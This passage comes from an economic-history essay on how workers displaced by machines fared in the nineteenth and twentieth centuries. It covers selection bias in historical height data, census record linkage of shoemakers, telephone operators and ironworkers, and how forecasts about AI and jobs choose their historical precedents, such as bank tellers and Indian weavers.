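First, they compared men who had enlisted within the same 90 days, when the job market could hardly have changed. In each of three such periods, men born around 1840 were 0.4 to 0.8 inches shorter than those born in 1831. Changes in the economy during enlistment can't explain this gap, but differences in age might. The same pattern would appear if the army attracted taller men among 30-year-olds and shorter ones among 23-year-olds.

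Komlos and A'Hearn tested that possibility with wealth recorded in the 1860 census. Soldiers aged 23 had about 60% of the wealth of northern white men their age, but those aged 30 had only 45%, so the older recruits seem to have been poorer relative to their peers than the younger ones. If poorer men were also shorter, the comparison understates the true decline in height.

Their second argument concerns pay. During the war, a soldier's total pay rose from 64% to 103% of civilian earnings in cities, and from 108% to 174% in the countryside. If pay had decided who enlisted, taller men should have joined in greater numbers as the war went on. Instead recruits got shorter, probably because patriotism had brought in men of all classes at the start and then faded. This counts against the job-market explanation for the Civil War years, but it also confirms that the type of man who enlisted could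 change quickly for reasons unrelated to childhood nutrition.

The third argument is about food and does not depend on soldiers. Komlos and A'Hearn cite an estimate that calorie output fell by 11% and protein output by 18% between 1840 and 1850. With less food, children would probably have grown less, unless some other change made up for it.

Bodenhorn, Guinnane and Mroz replied in *Diagnosing Sample-Selection Bias in Historical Heights* (2019) that their critics confuse "diagnosis with cure". They had designed the test to detect bias, not to correct it, and they denied that earlier researchers had understood the problem. They are right that a sample can pass the test and still be unrepresentative, particularly since the Union Army recruited for only about four years. A failed test also does not show how large the bias is or whether heights really fell.

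### Zimran's correction

Zimran (2018), in *Sample-Selection Bias and Height Trends in the Nineteenth-Century United States*, tried to measure the bias. He found the childhood census records of American soldiers born between 1832 and 1860 and compared their families with a random sample from the same censuses. This showed which kinds of boys were more likely to enlist. He also needed something that affected enlistment without affecting height, so he used Lincoln's share of the 1860 vote in each boy's county.

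In a county that strongly supported Lincoln, even healthy young men with good prospects might join the Union Army, while in a county that didn't, recruits were more likely to have had few other options, perhaps after a childhood illness that also stunted their growth. If recruits from counties with less support for Lincoln are shorter than otherwise similar recruits from counties with more, the army was attracting shorter men. The size of the difference indicates how much to correct for this.

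Lincoln's share of the vote was a good predictor of enlistment. An increase of 23 percentage points raised the chance of joining the Union Army by about 43%. Vote share had little relation to height after Zimran's correction.

For men born after 1846, who were too young for the war, he had to use peacetime Regular Army recruits. Nearly half of eligible men served in the Union Army at some point, but only about 2% of the later group joined the Regular Army, which had worse conditions and a poorer reputation. This drop in enlistment alone could produce a false decline in height. If the men who stayed out were always 1 inch taller than those who enlisted, the missing-share formula would put recruits 0.5 inches below the national average when half of all men served and 0.98 inches below when 2% did. Recruits' average height would fall by almost half an inch even if the population's height didn't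 change.

Zimran's results show the effect of the correction:

| Period of birth | Fall in height before correction | Fall after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1832–1846 | 1.24 inches | 0.94 inches |
| 1832–1860 | 1.29 inches | 0.64 inches |

The correction halves the fall in height over the whole period. If heights had not changed, a result this large would be fairly unlikely (p = 0.04). For men born before 1847, the correction makes a difference small enough to be due to chance. Most of the bias came from combining two very different armies in one series.

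The corrected heights also recover by about 0.3 inches after 1846. Komlos and A'Hearn welcome Zimran's figure of 0.94 inches as support but add a further decline of 0.38 inches from another study of men born in the 1850s and 1860s. Both accounts have heights falling before the late 1840s, but they differ on what happened next.

Mroz has argued that methods like Zimran's can fail when several hidden factors decide who enters a sample. Men entered Zimran's sample only if they enlisted and he could then find them in a census. But heights followed nearly the same trend among the soldiers he found as among all the soldiers in his military records. He also got similar results when he used votes for other candidates, and when he used the Regular Army for the entire period to avoid the change of source. Zimran acknowledges that he can't prove he has removed all the bias, because no random sample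 of heights from these years exists. The evidence still best supports a real but smaller decline in American heights.

Selection also exaggerated the damage from city life. In the uncorrected figures, men from counties with towns were 0.54 inches shorter than men from purely rural counties. Correcting for selection reduced the gap to 0.29 inches. In both comparisons, the uncorrected figures made early economic growth look worse for health than it was.

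Zimran's correction applies only to the United States, so it does not justify halving the decline in British heights. The British samples failed the stricter test, so they are weak evidence for the pessimists' view, but they do not show that British people were growing taller either.

Height is also a poor measure of how displaced workers themselves fared. A weaver who lost his trade at forty stayed the same height, though his children might have grown less if the family had less to eat. The likely bias in soldiers' and prisoners' heights therefore makes the past look worse than it was for later cohorts and for households with children. Early deaths usually make the past look better than it was for displaced workers, because a survey of survivors leaves out many of those who fared worst.

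## Following displaced workers from census to census

To learn how a displaced worker fared, a historian has to find the same person in records from before and after the machine arrived. Historians call this record linkage, and it is possible because censuses in Britain and the United States from about 1850 recorded most people's names, ages, birthplaces and occupations. Using computers, historians have followed tens of thousands of workers through the mechanisation of their trades, but they often fail to find most of the people they look for.

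### Finding the same person twice

Suppose the 1861 census of England lists Thomas Webb, a bootmaker aged 30, born in Kettering. In 1871 he should appear as a man of about 40 with the same name and birthplace. Checking everyone in the first census against everyone in the second would take about 450 trillion comparisons. The program therefore sorts people into blocks, such as men born in the same county within a few years of each other, and compares only people in the same block.

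Next, the program scores the candidates. Clerks misspelled names and people misremembered their ages, so requiring exact agreement would miss many true matches. Jaro-Winkler, a common measure of how alike two names are, runs from 0 to 1 and adds to the score when the names begin with the same letters. Webb and Webber score 0.93, while Webb and Wood score 0.55. The program combines the name scores with the difference in age and the agreement between birthplaces.

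The program then accepts a link if one man scores high and nobody else comes close. If the 1871 census has two Thomas Webbs of about 40 from Kettering, a cautious program rejects both.

Stricter matching rules produce fewer wrong links but miss more people. Precision is the share of accepted links that are right, and recall is the share of findable people whom the program links correctly. Suppose 800 of 1,000 bootmakers are alive and in the country ten years later. If the program accepts 250 links and 230 are right, its precision is 92% and its recall is 230/800, or 29%. *Record-linkage of entrepreneurs in the England and Wales Censuses 1851-91* reports similar results, with precision above 90% for 10% to 30% of the records being matched and recall of roughly 16% to 32%. By contrast, the ONS, the national statistics office, found 90% of the people in a long-running British sample who should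 have been in the 2021 census.

The choice of clues matters as much as the strictness of the rule. If one of the two Thomas Webbs is still a bootmaker in 1871, he is probably the right one. But a program that uses this clue will find men who stayed in the trade more easily than men who left, which makes displacement look rarer than it was. Matching on a man's address or his wife's name also favours men who stayed put or stayed married. *A First Full-Count Linking of English and Welsh Censuses, 1851-1921* uses some clues that can change between censuses to choose between very similar candidates, and describes the possible biases in detail for other researchers.

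### Lost people and false matches

The people who disappear between censuses include the dead, emigrants, women who changed their surnames and anyone with a common name. Losing people with common names distorts the results least, because a bootmaker called John Smith probably fared about as well as one called Thomas Webb. Deaths and emigration are more serious, since losing a trade can cause either, and emigrants may have done much better or much worse than the people who stayed.

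Women were so hard to follow that large linkage projects often left them out. Marriage registers help, because they connect a bride's old surname with her new one. The project that linked the full-count English and Welsh censuses used all of these registers and had half the gender bias of earlier methods. Diduch (2024), in *Applying Automated Methods to the Census and Women's Marriage Records, 1881–1911*, raised match rates for women in their twenties by 15 to 20 percentage points.

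A false match does a different kind of damage. It joins a bootmaker's early life to a stranger's later one, and the stranger probably does something else. About one English worker in thirty made boots in 1851, according to the newsletter Platypus Economics, so a random stranger would have some other job about 97% of the time. If 20% of bootmakers really leave the trade in ten years, but 15% of the links are false, the recorded rate of leaving is

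0.85 × 20% + 0.15 × 97% = 32%

More than a third of the recorded job changes never happened and are the result of false matches. Suppose that in another county, where machines arrived sooner, 40% of bootmakers really leave. The same calculation gives a recorded rate of 49%. The true gap between the counties is 20 points, but the recorded gap is only 17, because both figures include the same proportion of strangers' jobs. False matches therefore make any one group's working lives look too unstable and understate the difference between affected and unaffected workers.

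### Bootmakers in England

In the late 1850s, manufacturers adapted the sewing machine to heavy boot leather, and workers using it could produce more than four times as much as hand workers. In at least one district, thousands of bootmakers went on strike against it for more than a year.

The usual census categories can't show what happened next, because they put hand bootmakers and factory machinists in the same industry. The economic historian Hillary Vipond went back to the words people had used to describe their work. Researchers had tracked about 800 categories of occupation, but the original descriptions contain about 15,000 (Vipond 2022, *Granular Occupational Data in 19th Century Britain*). In her LSE thesis, *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (Vipond 2024), she used the finer categories to show that 152,000 craft jobs in English bootmaking disappeared between 1851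 and 1911, while 144,000 new jobs requiring different skills took their place. Total employment fell only slightly, from about 220,000 to 213,000.

Headcounts can't show whether the craftsmen themselves moved into the new jobs, so Vipond linked individuals between censuses. She found that machines had rarely displaced existing workers, "particularly men". The craft shrank mainly because young men stopped entering it.

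The finding about entry is easier to trust than the finding about incumbents. A historian can see young men disappear from the trade by counting bootmakers by age in each census, but needs linked records to tell whether a particular 40-year-old kept his place. The finding is also weaker for women than for men, although the first machines took over the stitching of uppers, which women had often done at home.

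Vipond writes in the thesis that young men "increasingly chose not to enter the trade". In the abstract of a newer paper, reproduced in the economics blog Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026), Vipond writes instead that opportunities "vanish for new entrants". A youth who turned down an apprenticeship for a better job on the railways lost nothing, while one who wanted an apprenticeship and couldn't get it may have lost a great deal. Both look the same in a census because neither is listed as a bootmaker.

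### American shoemakers after the McKay stitcher

American shoemakers fared worse. In 1861 factories began using a machine that let a low-skilled worker sew soles 60 times faster than a craftsman could by hand. Lyman Blake invented it, but it was named after Gordon McKay, who bought the patent. McKay leased out the machines and charged a royalty on every pair of shoes. By 1870 there were about 700 of them, all in just 15 counties.

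Cockriel (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the 19th Century United States*, used this concentration to measure the damage. A shoemaker in rural Iowa had little to fear from a factory in Massachusetts if shipping shoes between them cost too much. Cockriel calculated each county's exposure by adding up the machines in all other counties, and gave each machine less weight the more it cost to ship goods from there:

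exposure = sum of (machines in each other county × transport cost⁻ᶿ)

The exponent θ determines how strongly distance protects a shoemaker from machines. With θ at 8, one of the values Cockriel tried, a 10% higher transport cost cuts a machine's weight by more than half.

The most exposed counties were in New England, where industry was changing in many other ways. Cockriel therefore compared shoemakers with other craftsmen in the same places, such as carpenters and blacksmiths, and tested whether the gap between the two groups widened more where exposure was higher. He linked 30,126 shoemakers in the 1860 census to their records in both the 1870 and 1880 censuses, or 23% of the country's shoemakers.

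About 54% of shoemakers in the least exposed counties changed occupation within ten years, compared with almost 70% in the most exposed. Cockriel's introduction puts the gap at 23 points, but his main estimate, 7.6 points per standard deviation of exposure, implies 15 to 19. Shoemakers in more exposed counties were already leaving a little faster in the 1850s, before the machine arrived. Excluding Massachusetts removes that earlier trend and lowers the main estimate to 5.0 points, which is probably a safer figure for the rest of the country.

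Few of the displaced found comparable work. In the 15 counties with McKay machines, 19% of the former shoemakers worked in shoe factories in 1870, for lower pay than the craft had offered, and some had left the factories by 1880. Shoemakers in exposed counties were also more likely to become labourers or farmers, less likely to enter another craft, and no more likely to move away. Cockriel writes that those in the most exposed counties were about 6 points more likely to be labourers in 1880, but the estimates in his table imply about 2 points.

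The men from the most exposed counties ended up in occupations that paid 2.5% to 4.5% less. This may understate their losses, because it measures the typical pay of each occupation rather than what each man earned. A shoemaker who kept his trade but halved his prices to compete with a factory would be counted as having lost nothing.

Property is a better guide, because the American census asked about it in 1860 and 1870. In 1870, shoemakers in the most exposed counties had about 15% less property than the comparison with other craftsmen would predict, a loss worth 1.3 years of a shoemaker's wages. But this estimate leaves out men without recorded property, so it covers only the better-off, 77,467 of the 200,330 craftsmen in the sample. Men with no savings may have lost income or gone hungry instead.

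### Why the two shoe trades differ

Vipond's explanation is that when a technology spreads slowly, some customers still want the old product, and the existing craftsmen can supply them until they retire. The rate of decline in English craft bootmaking supports this. The craft shrank from about 220,000 jobs to about 68,000 over sixty years, or roughly 2% a year. If men worked for forty years and their ages were evenly spread, 2.5% of them would retire each year, so retirement alone could account for this 2% decline as long as few young men joined.

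The McKay stitcher spread faster. By 1871 factories were using it for 40% of American-made shoes. According to the census of manufacturers, employment in the industry fell from 123,000 in 1860 to 87,000 in 1870. That is a decline of 3.4% a year, too fast to come from retirement alone.

The American figures, however, come from a census that left out workshops with less than $500 of yearly revenue, so a struggling shoemaker could drop out of it without leaving his trade. Cockriel counts about 166,000 people in the industry in the 1870 population census, and his figures for managers imply about 150,000 in 1860. By that measure, employment rose by around 11%. Some of these people were cobblers who now only repaired shoes, so the craft of making them probably shrank quickly, but by less than 29%.

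Geography is a weaker explanation. In both countries, craft jobs disappeared almost everywhere, while the new jobs were concentrated in a few places. Nearly half of the new English jobs were in Northamptonshire and Leicestershire. If anything, distance should have protected Americans more, since no English village was very far from those two counties.

Vipond and Cockriel disagree partly because Vipond asks whether bootmakers lost their places in the trade, while Cockriel asks how much worse shoemakers did where competition was stronger. Thomas Webb could have spent his fifties mending factory boots for half his old income. By Vipond's measure he would count as an incumbent who was not displaced, but the loss might show up in a study like Cockriel's through his savings.

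Linkage errors probably widen the gap too. In Cockriel's data, 51% of the other craftsmen also changed occupation between 1860 and 1870, although the McKay stitcher didn't affect their trades. Americans did move between jobs a lot, but some of those changes are probably false matches. The American census gave only a person's state or country of birth, whereas the British one usually gave the parish, which makes it much easier to tell two men with the same name apart. Cockriel's conclusions still hold because they depend on differences between groups, which false matches shrink. His raw rates of leaving, which contrast most sharply with England's, are less reliable.

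Attrition is harder to judge. Cockriel's sample includes only shoemakers who survived the Civil War and appear in both the 1870 and 1880 censuses. A man who lost his trade in 1865 and died in 1875 is therefore missing even from the results for 1870. In England, many of the bootmakers who did worst could likewise have emigrated or died early. Speed remains the most convincing reason for the difference, but two countries are too few to separate it from the others.

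### Telephone operators and ironworkers

Telephone operators are a useful test of the speed explanation, because their jobs could disappear overnight. In the 1920s AT&T's operators connected calls by plugging wires into a board, and almost all of them were young white women born in the United States. The company then introduced dial telephones one city at a time, and in smaller cities it usually switched all its customers at once.

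In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2020) compared 261 small and medium-sized cities where AT&T had mechanised call switching by 1940 with similar cities where it had not. AT&T mechanised mainly because switching calls by hand had become too complicated in large networks. This makes the comparison more credible, since it would be misleading if the company had chosen cities where women's job prospects were already changing.

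After a switch, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as telephone operators fell by 50% to 80% and never recovered. Only about 2% of working women of that age were operators at any one time, but turnover was high, so the change may have closed off a first job for 10% to 15% of a generation at the peak. Yet the employment rate of young women did not fall. Offices hired more typists and secretaries, and restaurants hired more staff, for about the same pay as operators earned or slightly less. Other jobs made up for less of the loss in cities that depended on manufacturing, and during the Depression.

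The women who were already operators had a harder time. Ten years later, they were less likely to have a job than operators in cities that had not switched, and those who worked were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. Older operators were especially likely to have stopped working. Feigenbaum and Gross also compared the operators with other working women of the same age, race, marital status and neighbourhood. This matters because many women of the time left paid work when they married, regardless of what happened to their jobs.

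Marriage also made these women almost impossible to trace by surname. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that members of the public had built on the website FamilySearch, where descendants had often recorded both of a woman's surnames. They gave more weight to the kinds of women the trees under-represent. This corrects for recorded differences such as age, but may miss some unrecorded ones. A woman with no children is less likely to be added to a family tree, and a single woman who had made a career as an operator probably had the most to lose. If so, the true losses were larger than the estimates.

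The Swedish evidence shows a similar loss. Bengtsson, van Maarseveen and Poignant (2022), in *The Effects of Worker Displacement During the Industrial Revolution*, combined linked censuses with archives of the nineteenth-century iron industry. Ironworkers who lost their jobs as the industry changed ended up in occupations that paid about 10% less than the occupations of ironworkers who kept their jobs. They were also more likely to move within Sweden, and Bengtsson and colleagues think moving reduced the harm. American shoemakers did not move in response to the machine, which may be one reason they struggled.

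Many Swedes of that time also moved to America, so later Swedish censuses did not count them. The 10% figure exaggerates the average loss if displaced ironworkers emigrated more often than others and did well. And if the emigrants were mostly men who would have done well at home, their absence makes the outcomes available in Sweden look worse than they were.

### How much the missing could change

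Researchers can calculate how much missing people could change a result without guessing how those people fared. Suppose a historian looks for 100 displaced workers and links 30, of whom 21 have jobs. The true share with jobs is 21% if all 70 of the missing were out of work, and 91% if they all had jobs. These worst-case bounds come from putting the two most extreme values into the missing-share formula, and the gap between them always equals the share missing.

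A range of 21% to 91% is nearly useless, so historians have to add assumptions:

| Assumption about the 70 missing workers | Share of all 100 with jobs |
|---|---|
| None | 21% to 91% |
| They did no better than the linked workers | 21% to 70% |
| Their employment rate was within 20 points of the linked workers' 70% | 56% to 84% |
| They did as well as the linked workers on average | 70% |

Better records can also narrow the range. If burial registers show that 15 of the missing workers had died, 85 remain, and the bounds for these survivors become 25% and 89%. That is a small improvement for a lot of archival work, and the range now describes only the survivors, not all 100 workers.

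Comparing two groups widens the range of possible answers further. Suppose the historian also links 30 of 100 workers from an unaffected trade, and 24 of them have jobs. The displaced workers seem to be 10 points behind, but the true difference could be anywhere from 73 points behind to 67 points ahead, because each group has 70 missing people whose employment is unknown. Studies that compare groups usually avoid this problem by assuming that the missing people distort both groups' results equally, so the errors cancel. That assumption is reasonable for people who are missing because their names are too common to link, but much less reasonable for those who died or emigrated if losing a trade made either more likely.

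Cockriel's 23% link rate shows how much depends on the assumption. Among the men he linked, the rate of leaving was about 16 points higher in the most exposed counties than in the least exposed. If he linked the same share of men everywhere, the gap would disappear among shoemakers as a whole if the unlinked men in exposed counties had left about 5 points *less* often than unlinked men elsewhere:

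0.23 × 16 − 0.77 × 4.8 ≈ 0

Five points is not much, but the unlinked men would have had to respond to the machines in the opposite way from the linked ones, and it is hard to see why they would. Cockriel also repeated his analysis with two other sets of links, one based only on names, ages and birthplaces, and the other on family trees, which favour people who married and had children. The results were very similar, although the methods tend to lose different people. This is good evidence against a bias that comes from any one method, but it can't rule out bias from missing the men whom every method loses, such as those who died in the war.

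Nobody has a list of the correct matches for Victorian England, so Vipond developed a way to judge the quality of her links without one. She found that detailed birthplaces make British links highly accurate, and that her results on displacement held up under a range of linking rules. Nanayakkara and Christen (2025) support the general idea in *Unsupervised evaluation of a large-scale historical population linkage*, where their own methods for estimating link quality without known answers came close to the true figures when they could check.

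If the links are accurate, there are few false matches, which would have made bootmakers look more displaced than they were. But accurate links do not show what happened to the people who were not linked. The study of Victorian entrepreneurs had precision above 90% but still missed most of the people it was looking for. If a historian links 40% of bootmakers and nine in ten of those are still in the trade, the share of all bootmakers who stayed could be as low as 36%, because all the unlinked bootmakers may have left.

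Census counts by age offer a way to check that finding without linking individual records. Suppose England had 10,000 bootmakers aged 25 to 34 in 1861 and 8,800 aged 35 to 44 in 1871. If about 10% of men that age died in a decade, about 9,000 would have survived, so the trade lost only about 200 more men than deaths would explain. More could have left if others of the same age replaced them. But a mass departure would probably show up in the counts, because offsetting it would have required hundreds of men in their thirties to take up a dying craft.

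### When entrants bear the cost

A study that starts with people already in a trade can't include anyone who never entered it. Nobody can link Thomas Webb's nephew to the bootmaking job he would have had without the machine. Vipond can count the missing entrants, but a historian who wants to learn whether they suffered needs some way to guess which people would have entered the trade.

Shoemakers' children are the nearest substitute. Among American sons who had lived with a shoemaker father ten years earlier, 29% were shoemakers in 1860 and 12% were in 1870 (15% in Cockriel's introduction). In 1880 and 1900, the children from the most exposed counties were in occupations that paid up to 7.6% less, a bigger loss than their fathers' on similar measures. They were also up to 3 percentage points less likely to be full-time students in 1880. Cockriel found this even in counties without McKay machines,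 so children leaving school for factory jobs can't be the whole reason. He thinks their fathers' falling incomes also kept them out of school.

He then used a model to infer the monetary losses from how many people left the craft. He estimated that incumbents in the most exposed tenth of counties lost up to 2.2 years of wages, and their children 2.5. The losses totaled $39 million for the shoemakers and $27 million for the children, about as much as manufacturers saved by using the machine. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how costly it was to change jobs, so they are best read as orders of magnitude.

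Other young people gained access to the industry. Before the machine, the median property of new shoe workers' fathers was 40% higher than that of other young people's fathers. By 1870 it was 33% lower, and by 1880 it was 50% lower. The factories closed off a good craft to shoemakers' sons, but the worse jobs they created may have been a step up for the sons of poorer men.

Entrants fared better than incumbents in telephone operation, while the reverse seems to have been true in English bootmaking. One possible rule is that slow change spares incumbents but shuts out the young, while sudden change hurts incumbents but leaves the young free to find other work. American shoemaking fits the rule for sudden change only in part, because the young lost there as well as incumbents. Entrants' outcomes depended on whether other jobs of similar quality were growing nearby, as typing jobs were in the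 1920s. Whether such jobs are growing is also a question for young workers exposed to AI.

These problems don't affect the claim that total employment recovers, because counting workers doesn't require linking individuals between censuses. They do affect the claim that displaced incumbents recover. False matches make the past look worse if a forecaster relies on how many people left a trade, but better if the forecaster relies on the gap between displaced incumbents and other workers. Missing people probably also make the past look better, although the absence of successful emigrants has the opposite effect. For later cohorts, the risk is mainly that the past looks better than it was, because a forecaster may conclude that workers adjusted smoothly from the fact that incumbents kept their jobs, and so overlook people who never got one.

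## Which past transitions are used as precedents

To forecast what AI will do to workers, people draw on a reference class, the set of past cases they treat as comparable. Even perfect records of every American shoemaker and telephone operator would cover only two such cases. Others can be missing from the set, just as workers go missing between censuses, and the ones that remain may have turned out unusually well or unusually badly.

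### How an episode gets on the list

Quartz's *Every automation wave in history created more jobs than it destroyed* (2026) lists the tractor, factory electricity, the cash machine and the personal computer, a fairly typical selection. Each passes the test of having created more jobs than it destroyed, but almost any twentieth-century invention would pass, whether or not it replaced anyone, because the number of Americans in work rose over nearly any thirty years of the century.

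Farming is the starkest case on the list. The number of self-employed and family farmworkers in the United States fell from 7.6 million in 1950 to 2.06 million in 2000, a drop of 73%, or about 2.6% a year. That is close to the 2.5% a year that retirement alone could explain in English bootmaking, so farmers retiring while their children took other work could account for nearly all of the decline. Some farmers surely left for other reasons, but the decline is much better evidence about farmers' children than about someone who lost a farm at 45.

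To get on a list like this, an episode usually has to have left numbers, become a familiar story and happened in the country under study:

| Episode | Numbers on jobs or pay | Familiar in forecasts about AI | In a country forecasters usually study |
|---|---|---|---|
| American farming | Good | Yes | Yes |
| American bank tellers | Good | Yes | Yes |
| British hand-loom weavers | Good for wages | Yes | Yes |
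| British hand spinners | Rough estimates, mostly recent | Rarely | Yes |
| Indian spinners and weavers | Rough, disputed estimates | Rarely | No |

Forecasters need numbers, so they tend to choose precedents from rich countries in the twentieth century, where governments counted workers and new jobs were plentiful. That makes the past look better than it was. Choosing familiar cases can make it look better or worse. The weavers became famous because they suffered, and the tellers because they didn't suffer as people had expected. Precedents from a single country can also be chosen unevenly. Quartz cites research that electrification in Sweden created jobs without mass layoffs, but does not mention the country's displaced ironworkers, who ended up in worse-paid occupations.

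Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The Past and Future of Work*, reviewed how books and official reports on the future of work use history. Many of the books have a historical chapter, usually straight after the introduction, and tell much the same story. In this story, people lived in poverty for thousands of years until British inventions, which cost some people their jobs, made most people better off by the middle of the nineteenth century.

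Official reports give even less historical detail. A British commission said in 2017 that the past is almost always the best guide to the future, but covered economic and technological history since the seventeenth century in three short paragraphs. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, said employment was unlikely to fall substantially, partly because earlier technological revolutions had raised it on balance. The World Economic Forum writes about a "Fourth Industrial Revolution" but pays little attention to the first three.

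Schneider and Vipond wrote in the first version of their paper, from May 2023, that such limited history gives an "overly optimistic view" of past shocks. By November they had softened this to the claim that such history narrows and distorts expectations. The earlier wording fits their evidence better, because most of the accounts they describe are too optimistic.

Schneider and Vipond's own counterexamples are selected too. They cite hand spinners, bootmakers and telephone operators, but historians of technological unemployment naturally study trades that machines wiped out and have little to write about trades that adjusted without much trouble. Schneider and Vipond also draw their examples from Europe and the United States, though they call for more research that compares countries.

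### The case for reassurance

*The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) gives the best statement of the reassuring view. Mokyr and colleagues accept that the Industrial Revolution caused considerable distress, but deny that it caused large-scale unemployment. Factories destroyed the trades of hand-loom weavers and frame knitters quite rapidly after 1815, and the real incomes of most cottage workers fell while factory wages rose. But the early machines could do only a limited number of things and needed mechanics, supervisors and accountants, and new products created new industries. The weavers' children could become engineers or telegraph operators. Mokyr and colleagues call the transition "by and large a one-generation affair".

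They also think that later writers have exaggerated how much workers feared machines. The Luddites of Nottingham cared more about low wages and working practices than about machines. The Captain Swing rioters, who smashed threshing machines around 1830, were as angry about cheap Irish labour as about the machines. They agree that Yorkshire's wool croppers did set out to slow mechanisation. But working-class leaders complained a lot about long factory hours, which would be odd if machines had left people without work.

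That last point is weaker than it looks, because children in Manchester could work long hours while women in Suffolk had no work all winter. Mokyr and colleagues do not discuss the hand spinners, and Schneider published his estimates of the spinners' losses only years later. Their source for the one-generation transition is a study of weavers' families in Lancashire, where factory jobs eventually became easier to find than in most of the country. They also infer that displacement had been fairly small from economists' loss of interest in the "machinery question" in the late nineteenth century, when most of the people displaced by the power loom were already dead.

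Part of the disagreement is over what "technological unemployment" means. Some researchers use the term only when unemployment rises across the whole economy. Others use it whenever machines destroy jobs, even if other people find new ones. Mokyr and colleagues are probably right that machines did not cause lasting mass unemployment in Britain as a whole, but Schneider and Vipond have the better evidence on what happened to particular groups of workers.

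### Bank tellers and the year the story stops

The most popular modern precedent is the bank teller. When banks installed automated teller machines (ATMs), many people expected tellers to disappear. US Vice President J. D. Vance told the New York Times that America has "more bank tellers today than we did when the ATM was created". *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026) traces how the story spread from economists to bloggers and then politicians.

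The usual explanation is that ATMs made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Quartz reports that the average urban branch went from 20 tellers to 13 between 1988 and 2004, while the number of urban branches rose by 43%. Multiplying 13/20 by 1.43 gives 0.93, so on these figures the number of urban tellers fell by about 7%. National totals in Econlife (2015) rose slightly, from 500,000 in 1985 to 527,000 in 2002. By either measure, the number of tellers was fairly stable while ATMs spread. Deregulation in the same years also allowed banks to open more branches, so the growth in branches wasn't due to ATMs alone.

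After 2010 the number of tellers fell. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* counts 339,200 in 2025 and projects 294,500 by 2035. For earlier years, the University of Michigan's Ford School gives just under 300,000 in 1970 and about 600,000 in 2010. The lesson depends on which of these years a writer picks:

| Years compared | Change in teller jobs |
|---|---|
| 1970 to 2010 | Roughly doubled |
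| 1985 to 2002 | +5% |
| 1970 to 2025 | About +13% |
| 1985 to 2025 | −32% |
| 2010 to 2025 | −43% |
| 1970 to 2035 (projected) | About the same |

These totals come from different sources, which may count tellers differently. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* puts the decline since 2010 at nearly 30%, which implies a 2010 total of under 500,000. Oks counts only full-time tellers and finds that their number fell from 332,000 in 2010 to 164,000 in 2022. All three comparisons show a large decline, but its size is uncertain.

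Oks says Vance is simply wrong. Vance is still just about right if we use the Ford School's figure for 1970, but only because his comparison starts so early. The American workforce has also grown a great deal since then.

Oks blames the smartphone for the decline in teller jobs. The ATM took over some of tellers' tasks, while mobile banking removed most customers' reason to visit a branch. The number of commercial bank branches per person peaked in 2009 and has since fallen by nearly 30%. The Richmond Fed also links the closures to mobile and online banking. The story that teller jobs survived automation is therefore roughly true of the ATM, but those jobs have since declined. A forecaster who studies one technology at a time will tend to miss the next one, which may affect the same workers.

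Many retellings of the ATM story still stop early. Quartz's ends in 2004, and Fortune's (2026) ends in 2010. Fortune points out that ATMs were not much of a threat to a mid-career teller in the 1980s. Stopping in 2010 is reasonable for that teller, since someone aged 40 in 1985 would have turned 65 that year, but it leaves out most of the career of someone who became a teller at 22 in 2008 and was only 39 in 2025.

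None of these headcounts tracks individual tellers. The Bureau expects about 26,800 openings a year even as the occupation loses around 4,500 jobs a year, because so many tellers retire or move to other work. Banks could therefore employ fewer tellers without dismissing many people. Burning Glass found that job postings for tellers had dropped by almost two-thirds, which suggests that much of the harm falls on young people trying to enter the occupation. No version of the teller story shows whether they found work that was as good.

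### Spinners and weavers in India

British mills also displaced textile workers in India. In 1772 Henry Patullo, an official of the East India Company, predicted that demand for Indian textiles could never fall. NCERT's *India and the Contemporary World*, an Indian school textbook, introduces its section "Manchester Comes to India" with this prediction. According to Clingingsmith and Williamson's *Deindustrialization in 18th and 19th century India* (2008), India was a major textile exporter in the early eighteenth century, but by the middle of the nineteenth it had lost its whole export market and much of its home market, mainly to Britain.

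No British wage series or census includes the Indian cotton workers who lost their jobs. Ray (2009), in *Identifying the woes of the cotton textile industry in Bengal*, estimates that about 563,000 workers in Bengal had lost their jobs by 1860, and concludes that the industry there shrank by about 28%. If both figures describe the same loss, the industry had once employed around two million people. Ray's estimate of job losses is more than two and a half times the 213,000 hand-loom weavers whom Thompson counted in British cotton in 1833.

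Nobody recorded how much cloth Bengal produced, so Ray's numbers are uncertain estimates based on the industry's sales and use of raw materials. Nagar (2026), in *Indian deindustrialization revisited*, made new estimates for all of India from 1800 to 1940 by combining the total amount of material with plausible values for output per worker. The results depend heavily on the output assumed, as they do for Britain's hand spinners.

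Historians also disagree about when the decline began, which affects how much of it they can attribute to British machines. Ray dates Bengal's decline from the mid-1820s and argues that British technology explains it better than Britain's discriminatory trade policies, though the policies also hurt exports. Broadberry, Custodis and Gupta, in *India and the great divergence*, find that Indian industrial output fell slightly in the first three decades of the nineteenth century. Clingingsmith and Williamson date the worst of the decline from about 1750 to 1860, and consider local causes such as political fragmentation and drought alongside world prices.

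Spinning machines spread only from about 1770, so they can't have caused a decline that was already under way in 1750. The East India Company had also harmed weavers before British cloth did. NCERT describes weavers in Bengal and the Carnatic, in southern India, who were tied to the Company by loans and miserably paid. Some fled their villages, and others closed their workshops and became farm labourers.

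*The Crafts and Capitalism*, a history of hand weaving in colonial India, argues that skilled hand weaving survived competition from machines on a large scale. Ray likewise found that Bengal's industry survived at the top and bottom of the home market. But this does not show that the workers were safe, since a craft could survive even if 28% of the people in it lost their work. Weavers and spinners may also have fared very differently, because cheap factory yarn competed with what hand spinners made but was a raw material for weavers, as it had been in Lancashire.

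The case that machines displaced many workers is strongest for Bengal after the mid-1820s. Even if British machines caused only half of the job losses Ray estimates, they put about 280,000 people out of work. Adding these people to the record barely affects the claim that total employment recovers, because Britain gained about 7.5 million jobs between 1760 and 1860. It matters much more for claims about displaced workers, because a spinner in Bengal could not take a job in a Manchester mill.

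Forecasters could repeat this mistake by counting only the jobs in countries that lead in AI and robotics. The Conversation cites an International Labour Organization report that automation threatened over two-thirds of Southeast Asia's 9.2 million textile and footwear jobs.

### How a long horizon hides the losses

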